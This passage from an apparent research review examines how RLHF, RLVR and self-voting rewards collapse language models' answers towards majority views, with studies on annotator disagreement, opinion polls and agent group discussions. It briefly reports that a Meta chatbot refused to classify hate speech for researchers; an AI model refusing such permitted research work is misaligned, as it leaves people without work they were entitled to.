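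Preference matching worked poorly on real text. A one-word verdict has only two possible values, but a paragraph has an enormous number, nearly all of them gibberish, and the entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over them. Xiao and colleagues found that the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with preference matching, against about 7 with standard RLHF. High perplexity is a sign of unnatural text. They therefore restricted matching to responses that were reasonably probable under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for everything else.

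To test this version, they trained models on a public dataset of human preferences and compared how the trained model and the reward model divided probability between two responses to the same prompt. The average KL divergence between the two models' distributions fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Quality declined somewhat. Perplexity for Llama-2-7B rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response became more than twice as long.

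This is weaker evidence about minority opinions than it may appear. If a model only exaggerated the reward model's leaning, the divergence on a pair could never exceed log 2 (about 0.69). The average of 2.23 must therefore come largely from pairs where the trained model gave too little probability to the response the reward model favoured. A likely reason, Xiao and colleagues suggest, is that a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is far less probable than a short one whatever opinion it expresses. Their measure therefore reflects differences in length as well as in opinion. It also compares the model with a reward model, not with a population whose split of opinion is known.

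Slocum and colleagues reach a closely related solution by observing that the KL penalty does two jobs. One part of it keeps the model's answers probable under the reference model, and the other rewards spread. They give the second part its own weight, α, while β continues to control the first. The optimum for two answers becomes

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(β/α) × *p*(*y*)^(1/α)

where *p*(*y*) is the share of raters who prefer *y*. Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a 60/40 reference model would move only to 61% on our post, instead of 99%. In practice, however, they got the best results somewhere between standard training and full proportionality, because quality fell as α rose.

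They suggest that noise in the data may be one cause. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and much of this may have been random error. A model that reproduces every split among raters also reproduces their errors, whereas sharpening removes some of those errors, as a majority vote does. Xiao and colleagues make a similar concession by asking for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, which a developer would first have to identify.

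### Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives

Researchers often explain the loss of diversity by which direction of KL divergence training minimises. Suppose 60% of people answer "hateful" and 40% answer "not hateful", while a model always answers "hateful". Forward KL divergence averages over people's answers, and it is infinite here because the model gives "not hateful" no probability. Reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, and it is only log(1/0.6), about 0.51. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore describes SFT, which minimises forward KL, as mode-covering (others say mass-covering), because the model must give some probability to every common answer. It describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which minimises reverse KL, as mode-seeking, because the model can settle on one common answer and neglect the rest.

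But both divergences are zero when the model reproduces the target exactly, so for a model flexible enough to do that, the direction doesn't affect the optimum. The target matters more. In RLHF the target is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the rewards, not the human distribution, and at an inverse temperature of 10 that target is 98% "hateful". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and shows that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for several correct answers, the target is usually concentrated whichever direction the penalty takes. Successful optimisation then reduces diversity, and a better training algorithm would only do so more reliably.

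*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a forward KL penalty. Each answer's probability is β times its reference probability, divided by the distance between its reward and a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can apply this to our post, using Bradley-Terry rewards and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability. With β at 0.1, "hateful" gets 89%, compared with 98% under the usual reverse penalty. With β at 0.01, it gets 99%. The forward penalty is an improvement because it never removes the minority answer completely, but it still gives that answer far less than 40%.

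*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* goes further and traces the collapse to maximising average reward, whatever penalty is added. This is consistent with the calculation at the start of this section, where the average reward was a straight line in *q* and so had its maximum at one end.

### One reward model for two groups

So far the reward model has captured the 60/40 split correctly, but not who was on each side. Suppose, as before, that the annotators come in equal numbers from two communities, and that 80% of one and 40% of the other call the post hateful. The reward gap is log 1.5, the same as if both communities had split 60/40.

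Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this observation into what they call an impossibility result. If group *u* makes up a share η of the raters, a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences. They prove that its parameters must then differ from those that suit group *u* by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4*D*

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from the others'. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences. *D* bounds the size of the reward model's features. A second theorem extends the bound to the language model, which falls short of the best result for the group by an amount that also grows with ε and 1 − η. A small group with distinctive preferences therefore has the largest guaranteed loss.

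"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem shows that one reward model cannot be ideal for each of several groups that want different things. It does not show that a model must lose the overall split of views, since the weighted average is that split. But the average does lose the link between views and the people who hold them. This matters most for steerability, because a model needs that link to answer as a member of one community would.

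The experiments show that a modest imbalance between groups can be enough to disadvantage the smaller one. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes and trained reward models on mixtures of their comparisons. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the second group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy fell to 49%, about chance, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at 72% or 73% in all the unequal mixtures. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, even though a review can be both positive and short.

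Their remedy trains a separate reward model for each group and then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off. This requires knowing or inferring which group each annotator belongs to. In the simulation, an algorithm sorted all the annotators correctly by comparing their choices across many pairs. Real preference data can be less informative. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

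### When the model's own majority is the reward

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which sets rewards by majority vote among a model's own answers, with no people involved. The model samples many answers to a question that has no reference answer. The most common answer becomes the reference, and every sample that matches it receives a reward of 1. The method improved performance in mathematics, where a model's most frequent answer is often correct.

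Suppose a model that labels a post "hateful" 60% of the time is trained to match the majority vote among its own answers. In a large sample, the majority would be "hateful", training would raise that answer's probability, and the next vote would be more lopsided. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its probability. In the limit, the responses that give the winning answer keep their frequencies relative to one another. The model could therefore still give varied reasons for "hateful" after "not hateful" had disappeared, which would make the loss harder to notice.

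The label that wins may not be the one most annotators chose. A model that initially answers "hateful" 45% of the time would converge on "not hateful", whatever the annotators said. With small samples, "not hateful" could also win the vote by chance, as it can with a small panel of annotators.

Experiments on mathematics problems are consistent with this. He and colleagues trained a small model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward for low-entropy answers. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. When they trained on majority votes with sets of 512 or more problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as the model became confident in wrong answers. This did not happen with sets of 128 or fewer, which they consider safe, and for mathematics they are. But in the run with 32 problems, the model soon gave nearly unanimous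 answers, and unanimity would itself be an error on a disputed post.

Most work on this method treats the minority answer as a possibly correct answer that the vote missed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) observes that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows formally that the vote discards information in the full spread of samples. *JURY-RL* rewards the most common answer only if the proof checker Lean verifies it, and its models give more diverse responses than models trained on correct answers. A proof checker can't settle disputed judgements, such as whether a joke is hateful, so this safeguard isn't available for them.

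### Where the theory stops

All these derivations concern a model's answers to prompts it was trained on. They predict that a model rewarded for giving majority labels on hate speech will give those labels. But RLVR mostly uses mathematics and code questions, so only experiments can show whether its effects carry over to a post like ours.

There are reasons to expect either result. He et al. found that the confidence a model gained on one mathematics problem sometimes improved its answers to unseen problems, so a change in confidence can spread beyond the training prompts, at least within mathematics. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reinforcement learning, despite its mode-seeking objective, preserves more of a model's earlier knowledge than SFT does. If so, training on algebra might leave the model's view of our post largely unchanged.

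Preference training does cover disputed subjects, but its raters compare whole responses. If most of them prefer a response that gives both views, the same formula pushes the model towards it. Overton pluralism could therefore improve while the variety between answers shrinks.

A model's probabilities may also still contain the annotators' split after its answers have stopped showing it. If the reference model is evenly divided and training at an inverse temperature of 10 raises the probability of "hateful" to 98%, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, and taking the tenth root recovers the 60/40 split. Slocum and colleagues' formula implies this for any optimum that RLHF or DPO reaches, though the result also includes any leaning the reference model had. With majority labels as the reward, the same kind of correction could recover only the reference model's original split, because the annotators'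 split never entered the training. If there is no KL penalty, the optimum is exactly 100% and the probabilities contain no information about the minority.

Even then, the model might be able to estimate how people would split, because the reward depends on its verdict about the post, and the training may never have included a question about what share of people would agree.

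## Reasoning models tested against annotators' disagreement

Ni and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether RLVR changes how a model handles a post like ours. They asked reasoning models and ordinary chatbots to predict how annotators had split, and concluded that RLVR-style reasoning makes these predictions worse when annotators disagree strongly. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because four of their five reasoning models were never trained with RLVR.

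### Predicting the annotators' split

The experiment used five datasets. In the Gab Hate Corpus, the task is to judge whether a post from the social network Gab is hate speech. Three datasets come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and the task is to judge whether a comment expresses a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. In HelpSteer2, the task is to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Ni and colleagues kept only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may just have clicked the wrong button.

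They drew 1,000 items at random from each dataset. They also picked 200 contested items, where at least two annotators dissented and the minority cast between a third and a half of the votes, as in our 60/40 post.

They tested five pairs of models, with 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters. Each pair had a reasoning model, which they class as RLVR, and an ordinary chatbot, which they class as RLHF. The largest pair was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The chatbots answered both directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to write out its reasoning first. Every prompt contained the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider how readers might disagree. Half of the runs also included five examples, each showing how human annotators had split on it.

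The researchers asked the models either to state the percentage of annotators who would say yes or to name the label most annotators would choose. They repeated the second question ten times and counted the yes answers. The stated percentages were closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons on contested items. However, a model that predicted the majority label perfectly would give the same answer all ten times, so the second method would show no disagreement. The main results therefore use the stated percentages, and they measure how well models estimate disagreement rather than how well they reproduce it in repeated answers.

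### What counts as a win

Ni and colleagues compared the reasoning models with the ordinary ones in 50 settings (five sizes, five datasets, with and without examples). On contested items, the reasoning models did better in 18% of the comparisons on DistAlign, the average error of the predicted share. On random items, they did better in 62% of the comparisons on DistAlign and 40% on VarCorr, which measures whether a model can identify the items that divide people.

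The scores for the individual models show that a reasoning model counted as winning only if it did at least as well as its ordinary counterpart both with and without chain of thought. If all three were equally good, the reasoning model would win about a third of the time, not half. By that standard, a win rate of 18% is poor, 40% is slightly better than chance, and 62% is very good.

On contested items too, the result depends on whether the ordinary models use chain of thought. The reasoning models beat ordinary models with chain of thought in 11 of 50 comparisons, and the same models without it in 25 of 50. The averages for the runs without examples show the same pattern.

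| Average error on contested items, no examples (lower is better) | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse than chain-of-thought prompting on all five datasets, but better than direct answers on four. Writing out reasoning was not in itself the problem, since chain of thought reduced the ordinary models' error in 70% of comparisons on contested items and 72% on random ones.

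Part of that gain may come from the prompt. The chain-of-thought version included an instruction to reason about "the clarity or ambiguity of the post's content". The reasoning models received the prompt used for direct answers, which lacked this instruction. A fairer test would have instructed both kinds of model to consider ambiguity.

Some independent evidence supports chain of thought. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) asked models and people to judge how probable an effect was, given one or more of its causes. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the rank correlation with human judgements, up to about 0.85, for the models that had matched them least without it. This correlation shows whether a model orders the cases as people do, but not whether it captures the spread of opinion on each case.

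More reasoning did not help the reasoning models much. Ni and colleagues made four of them reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", a method that improves results in mathematics. Doing this once or twice made no significant difference on contested items. SimBench likewise found that extra reasoning did not make models better at simulating human answers.

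Examples reduced the error on random hate speech posts in 80% of comparisons but increased it in every comparison on HelpSteer2. Larger models were better at predicting the majority label in 87% of settings, but better at predicting the split on contested items in only 57%.

### A guess of 50% beats almost every model

On the contested items, the minority share was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered "50%" to everything would never be wrong by more than 0.167. Of the 150 errors that Ni and colleagues report for stated percentages on these items, only five are below that limit. A low error in any of these results therefore mostly shows that a model's estimates stay near the middle, which doesn't require understanding why a post divides people.

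The small number of votes adds to the problem. If only 20% of the wider population would dissent on a post, five random annotators would still produce exactly two dissenting votes about one time in five, and the post would enter the contested set. A model that correctly estimated 20% would then score worse than one that estimated 40%, so choosing items for their close votes favours models whose estimates are closer to an even split.

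VarCorr on the random items better tests whether a model can predict which items people disagree about. On that measure, the reasoning models came first in 40% of comparisons, and Ni and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of model.

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on 1,250 to 2,000 items per dataset, using soft labels from human votes and a squared-error penalty. On random hate speech posts, DeBERTa did better than large models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It had a VarCorr of 0.55 and an error of 0.115, while the best results from any large model's stated percentages were 0.46 and 0.135.

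The small models' results on contested items need the same caution as the others. ModernBERT had an error of only 0.094 on the contested HelpSteer2 items, about half that of the best large model, but this was because its estimates were close to even. Its VarCorr on the random HelpSteer2 items was 0.003, so it had learned almost nothing about which pairs of answers divide people. On contested hate speech posts, where it had apparently not learned to give near-even estimates, its error was 0.246 and the large models did better.

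### One guideline, many readers

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read the outputs of R1 and V3 on 40 Gab posts where the two models' predictions differed most. Annotators had disagreed on half of the posts and agreed on the rest. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning treated the guideline as a rule that every annotator would apply in the same way. V3's reasoning gave more weight to readers' different backgrounds, although both models had the same instruction to consider them.

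One post claimed that technology companies were meeting in secret to steal an election for "the left". R1's reasoning did not count the left as a protected group under the guideline, while V3's included the possibility that people who identify with the left would find the post offensive.

V3's estimate had a higher variance than R1's in 87.5% of the cases, which helps when annotators are divided but hurts when they agree. For a post that read only "DEFEND EUROPA", V3 predicted that 60% of annotators would choose hate speech and R1 predicted 30%, but no annotator had chosen it. V3's higher estimates did not always reflect greater sensitivity to readers; Ni and colleagues noticed that exclamation marks and capital letters tended to raise the ordinary models' hate speech scores.

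They suggest that training on mathematics and code leads reasoning models to concentrate on the objective parts of a prompt. This is plausible, and would be an example of training on one kind of problem carrying over to another. But R1 and V3 are a poor pair for explaining a deficit, because R1 was no worse at predicting how annotators split, although the two models' reasoning differed in style. On the contested Gab posts, without examples, R1's average error was 0.206 and V3's with chain of thought was 0.207.

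### Four of the five reasoning models had no RLVR

According to its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek made the four smaller reasoning models, known as distilled models, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning texts generated with R1. The models learned to reproduce R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards, so no program rewarded them for correct answers.

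R1 itself was trained with RLVR, but also with SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded human preferences as well as correct answers. Even R1 is therefore not a pure example of RLVR.

The RLHF and RLVR labels are least reliable for the smallest pair of models. Ni and colleagues could not use Meta's own 8-billion-parameter chatbot as the RLHF model because it refused to classify hate speech, so they used Tulu 3.1, a later version of Tulu 3. But Tulu 3.1's developers had finished its training with RLVR, while the model classed as RLVR had no such training.

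Separating R1 from the distilled models changes the result. The table averages the errors on contested items over all five datasets, with and without examples.

| Models | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs with a distilled model (40 comparisons) | 0.255 | 0.222 | 0.262 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (10 comparisons) | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.227 |

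The distilled models beat ordinary models with chain of thought in only 5 of 40 comparisons. R1 beat V3 with chain of thought in 6 of 10 comparisons, and V3 without it in 7 of 10. Ten comparisons are too few to show that R1 is better, especially since three of the five datasets come from the same collection of comments. But R1 and V3 are the only pair that could show harm from RLVR, and their results don't show any.

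DeepSeek built its 70-billion-parameter distilled model from the same Llama 3.3 chatbot that Ni and colleagues used for comparison, so comparing the two gives evidence about distillation. After fine-tuning on R1's outputs, the model did worse in all ten comparisons than the original did with chain of thought, although it beat the original's direct answers in seven. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning seems to have been less useful for this task than asking the original model to reason. The extra instruction about ambiguity may account for some of the difference.

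SFT alone could cause this kind of harm if its examples contain reasoning that moves confidently to a single answer. The examples may matter as much as whether the developer used reinforcement learning.

### Swapping reasoning between models

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in a second study, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested seven open reasoning models on all three parts of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human votes per item. The parts are SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. In αNLI, people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose the better of two explanations for what happened in between.

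Chen and colleagues measured the scores models gave each answer before they began reasoning and after they finished. The Jensen-Shannon distance between these scores and the human votes fell in 19 of 21 cases. Both exceptions came from one model, Seed-OSS, on MNLI and SNLI.

Accuracy, meaning agreement with the majority label, did not always improve at the same time. It rose for every model on SNLI and αNLI, but fell for five of the seven on MNLI. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 on MNLI, for instance, fell from 69% to 64% even though its overall distribution moved closer to the human votes, with the distance falling from 0.093 to 0.080.

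The researchers tested whether the improvement came from the reasoning text or from the model reading it. They inserted the reasoning that one model had written about an item into another model's context and recorded the second model's scores for each answer. With seven writers and seven readers, this gave 49 combinations for each part of ChaosNLI. They then calculated how much of the variation in the average results came from the text and how much from the model reading it.

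| Share of variation explained by | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: model | Distance from human votes: text | Distance from human votes: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| αNLI | 99.4% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 76.9% |

Given the same reasoning texts, different models reached almost the same accuracy. The text largely determined the top answer, but how the remaining probability was divided depended mainly on the model. On MNLI, the ranking of the three answers also depended much more on the model (71%) than on the text (13%).

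The reason may be that reasoning texts usually end by announcing an answer, such as "So, A must be the correct choice", and seldom say how likely the alternatives are. Chen and colleagues cut the texts into ten parts and asked for an answer after each. On MNLI, the text explained 18% of the variation in accuracy after seven parts, 65% after nine and 99.5% at the end, so much of its influence came from the closing sentences.

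### Raw scores and actual answers

Before it generates a word, a language model computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary. The standard formula, softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, which greatly magnifies the gaps between them. Chen and colleagues instead divided each answer's raw score by the total for all the answers, so their distributions do not show how often a model would give each answer.

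Suppose the raw scores for three answers are 20, 16 and 14. Dividing each by the total gives 40%, 32% and 28%. Softmax gives about 98%, 2% and 0.2%, which is how often the model would give each answer at the standard temperature of 1. Dividing by the total can therefore make a model that almost always gives the same answer look as if its answers vary widely.

If the first method makes every distribution too flat, reasoning could reduce the distance from the human votes just by widening the gap between the top answer and the rest. The same change could make the model's actual answers less varied. Chen and colleagues describe reasoning as gathering probability around one answer, so their result is compatible with a loss of variety.

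The main robustness check repeated the analysis of variation on MNLI with softmax, but at a temperature of 10, which shrinks the gaps tenfold before exponentiating. The example above becomes about 45%, 30% and 25%, so the distributions remain flat. The model still explained 77% of the variation and the text 13%. This result supports the conclusion about what the text controls, but it doesn't show that reasoning improves the distribution of a model's actual answers.

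### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues compared a reasoning model with the same model before it had reasoned. Ni and colleagues' closest comparison was between reasoning models and direct answers, and the reasoning models had lower errors on four of five datasets when given no examples. Their negative result came from comparing reasoning models with a stronger baseline, an ordinary model that also reasons, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

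The questions also differed. Ni and colleagues asked what percentage of annotators would choose a label, while Chen and colleagues asked for the model's own answer and never mentioned annotators. Meister and colleagues showed with coin flips that models can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

In Ni and colleagues' data, the result depends on whether models state percentages or have their answers sampled. On contested items, the distilled reasoning models beat ordinary models with chain of thought in 5 of 40 comparisons using stated percentages, but in 28 of 40 using ten sampled answers. They did so despite running at a slightly lower temperature (0.6 instead of 0.7), which should have made their answers less varied. None of these models represented the split well by sampling, and the distilled models' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.46. But a researcher who had used only sampled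 answers would probably have reached the opposite conclusion about distilled reasoning models.

The test items may also affect the results. An NLI item consists of two short sentences, and people disagree largely over how to read them. The hate speech prompts included a definition listing assaults on dignity, calls for violence and offensive language. A model can apply that definition like a set of rules, a tendency Ni and colleagues saw in R1. Neither study varied only the items, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

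In a third line of work, researchers test whether techniques that use more computation on each answer carry over from mathematics to predicting annotators' disagreement. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tried three such techniques in a competition on this task. Averaging the model's predictions and taking a majority vote both consistently improved the results. Best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest, did not. It is less clear what the "best" answer means when predicting how people will disagree than when one answer is correct.

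### Groups of agents that agree too often

In the studies described so far, each model worked alone. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports a test of whether groups of models preserve the disagreement in human groups. The experiment used 100 recorded discussions of the Wason card task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "a vowel always has an even number on the back". The correct choice is every visible vowel and every visible odd number, and most people get it wrong at first.

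For each human participant, Shao created an agent that started with the answer that person had given before the discussion. The agents then discussed the task among themselves. They all ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. Since the two modes returned the same model identifier, the comparison reflects the use of reasoning more than differences in training, although other settings may have differed.

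Among the 45 groups in which every human spoke, 51% of the human groups ended with everyone giving the same answer, compared with 85% in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this subset after seeing the results, because silent participants made human groups in the full set look less united than they were. A different correction, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps.

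Further tests suggest that the two modes reached agreement in different ways. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, the share of groups reaching full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%. In reasoning mode it was still 91%, and those groups always agreed on the correct answer. The reasoning agents had mostly solved the puzzle by themselves and dropped their assigned answers. Only 17% of them kept their assigned answer throughout the main discussions, compared with 35% in chat mode.

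Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so the agents could not rely on the familiar solution. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

This is a failure if the aim is to simulate people, since the simulated groups lose minority answers that real groups keep. It is weaker evidence about disputed judgements, because the card task has a correct answer and a minority answer is often a mistake. Shao also simulated a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. The agents moved less from their assigned opinions than the students did from their own, and so converged too little. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from puzzles apply to moral questions.

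### Likelihoods between certain and impossible

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested everyday judgements with no strictly correct answer, such as how likely it is that someone whose bicycle tyre was flat pumped air into it. For each of 210 such items, between 25 and 30 people gave a likelihood from 0 to 100. The researchers then asked eight reasoning models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same questions 30 times each.

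The models matched people fairly well on items that people found very likely or very unlikely. They did worse on the items in between, because they rarely gave scores near the middle of the scale. Their repeated answers also varied too little. On all 210 items, Gemini 3's 30 scores were less spread out than the human scores. A fresh group of people who rated 30 of the items had about the same spread as the first group, so the human variation was reproducible.

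Raising the temperature often made the models produce random text before their answers became as varied as people's. Asking the models to adopt different personas had little effect. Combining the answers of all eight models gave a closer match to the human distribution, but the second human group still matched it better.

For every item, the statistical test was consistent with the human ratings having a single peak, so people seem to have differed in degree rather than dividing into two camps, as in a 60/40 split. The models' ratings varied too little to reproduce these gradations of opinion, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models would miss a dissenting camp.

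The study also cannot show that reasoning caused the problem, because all eight models were reasoning models. Kamath and colleagues did compare low and high reasoning settings on 30 items, and found no significant difference in any model's median score. Training could be the cause, or the models might have been just as uniform without it.

The reasoning texts contained more information about uncertainty than the final scores did. Of 100 sampled texts, 90 explicitly discussed alternatives, for example that the owner might take the bicycle to a shop. Gemini 3 also wrote longer texts for items on which people disagreed more (rank correlation 0.50). This difference between the texts and the scores fits Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning determines the top answer but conveys little about how to weigh the alternatives.

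### Newer models

More recent studies mostly test whether models have difficulty with the same items as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 13 models and 14 text-labelling studies, each with three human annotators. In the seven studies whose annotators were more consistent, the models' average agreement with a held-out human label was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the divisive texts. Disagreement among several models may therefore help identify contested items, even if each model gives a confident answer.

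*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests some of the latest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Three people answered each question, and both people and models could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models chose that option more often when the three people agreed less. When most models differed from a human annotator, the model had typically declined to take a side and the person had taken one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, however, the most common mismatch was the opposite answer. These three models may still have disagreed with people less often overall, since this result covers only the types of mismatch and not their frequency.

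An uncertain answer to a divisive question is a useful warning, but it does not show which views people hold or how many hold them. If a model answers "hard to say" about our post, that signals disagreement but does not represent the 40. Neither study compares models before and after RLVR.

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) comes closer to the training question because it applied reinforcement learning directly to subjective tasks. In mathematics, successful RLVR usually makes a model's reasoning longer and its answers more accurate, but here the reasoning became much shorter after about 70 training steps. A version of the model that answered without reasoning had improved faster, so the reward favoured brief answers. Requiring explicit reasoning, or a high level of it, also lowered scores on most of the subjective tasks, although the open model Mistral-7B benefited throughout.

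These scores measure agreement with a reference label. They show that reasoning does not always help even with finding the expected answer to a subjective question, but a model could score well and still fail to predict how many people would disagree. To isolate the effect of RLVR on how well a model represents disagreement, researchers would need to train the same model with and without verifiable rewards and test both versions on items with many annotator votes, using both stated percentages and sampled answers.

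## Opinion surveys answered by base and post-trained models

Several developers release both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so researchers can ask them the same questions. Opinion surveys suit this comparison because pollsters have already recorded how thousands of people divide over each question.

### The first comparisons with polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA test from 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer letter, and compared these distributions with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

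Most questions had answers on a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They converted this distance into a similarity score, where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

Models tuned on human feedback generally matched public opinion less closely than base models did. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.79 for similarity to political moderates, while its text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.71. The gap was larger for very conservative people (0.77 against 0.66) than for liberals (0.77 against 0.72). On one question, text-davinci-003 assigned a probability of over 99% to approving of Joe Biden. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match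 with that group only modestly.

The effect was much smaller for AI21 Labs' models. The tuned model scored at most 0.03 lower than the untuned one for any ideological group, and slightly higher for liberals. The effect may therefore depend on how a developer tunes its models, although neither company had described its models fully enough to show that each pair differed only in tuning.

Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with models that included the open Llama, Llama 2 and Gemma families, using questions from international surveys and a personality questionnaire. The base model was closer to the human answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The Jensen-Shannon distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and those of American respondents was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 after it. But even the closest base model, at a distance of 0.36, was further from the American respondents than Japanese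 respondents were, at 0.26.

Both studies relied on the probabilities of answer letters, so they measured emulation, not estimation.

### Consensus questions and divisive questions

*SimBench* extends the comparison beyond opinion polls. Its 20 datasets include moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, as well as OpinionQA and ChaosNLI. The main part has 7,167 questions, and each prompt describes the population whose answers the model should predict.

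A model's score is

*S* = 100 × (1 − model's error / average error of an even guess)

where error is total variation distance and the average covers all questions in the same dataset. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always spreads its answers evenly over the options scores 0 on average. Of the 45 models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

For 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, the researchers sorted the questions by how much people disagreed and calculated the average change in score at each level. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people split evenly across all the options. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8.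 The correlation between entropy and the change in score was −0.94.

With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Our 60/40 post has an entropy of 0.97, well into the range where the post-trained models did worse. A 90/10 post has an entropy of 0.47, so on average post-training would help with it.

The correlation is so strong partly because it comes from averages over many questions. A regression on individual questions that included entropy, the dataset and the model explained only 17% of the variation in error. Entropy therefore predicts the average effect of post-training much better than it predicts how well a model will do on any one question.

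Some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may also come from giving fairly even answers to everything. In the main part of SimBench, an even guess has an average error of 0.335. In a dataset with that average, an even guess would score about 70 on our post and about −49 on a unanimous yes-or-no question. A base model that had learned nothing about either question would therefore appear to be good at representing disagreement and bad at representing consensus. This is a real possibility because the overall scores were low, with 15.9 for the best base model and only 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

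### Separating lower entropy from other effects

The best models in SimBench are all post-trained, which may seem odd if post-training hurts on divisive questions. The paper explains this with a mediation analysis, which splits the average effect of post-training into the part due to lower entropy and the part due to everything else.

In one regression, post-training lowered the normalised entropy of a model's predictions by an estimated 0.11. In a second, a one-unit increase in that entropy was associated with a 15.6-point higher score, with other factors held constant. Multiplying the two unrounded estimates gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The second regression also showed a direct effect of post-training of +6.46 points, which the researchers attribute largely to better instruction-following. The total effect was +4.72 points, so on average the benefits outweighed the loss from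 lower entropy.

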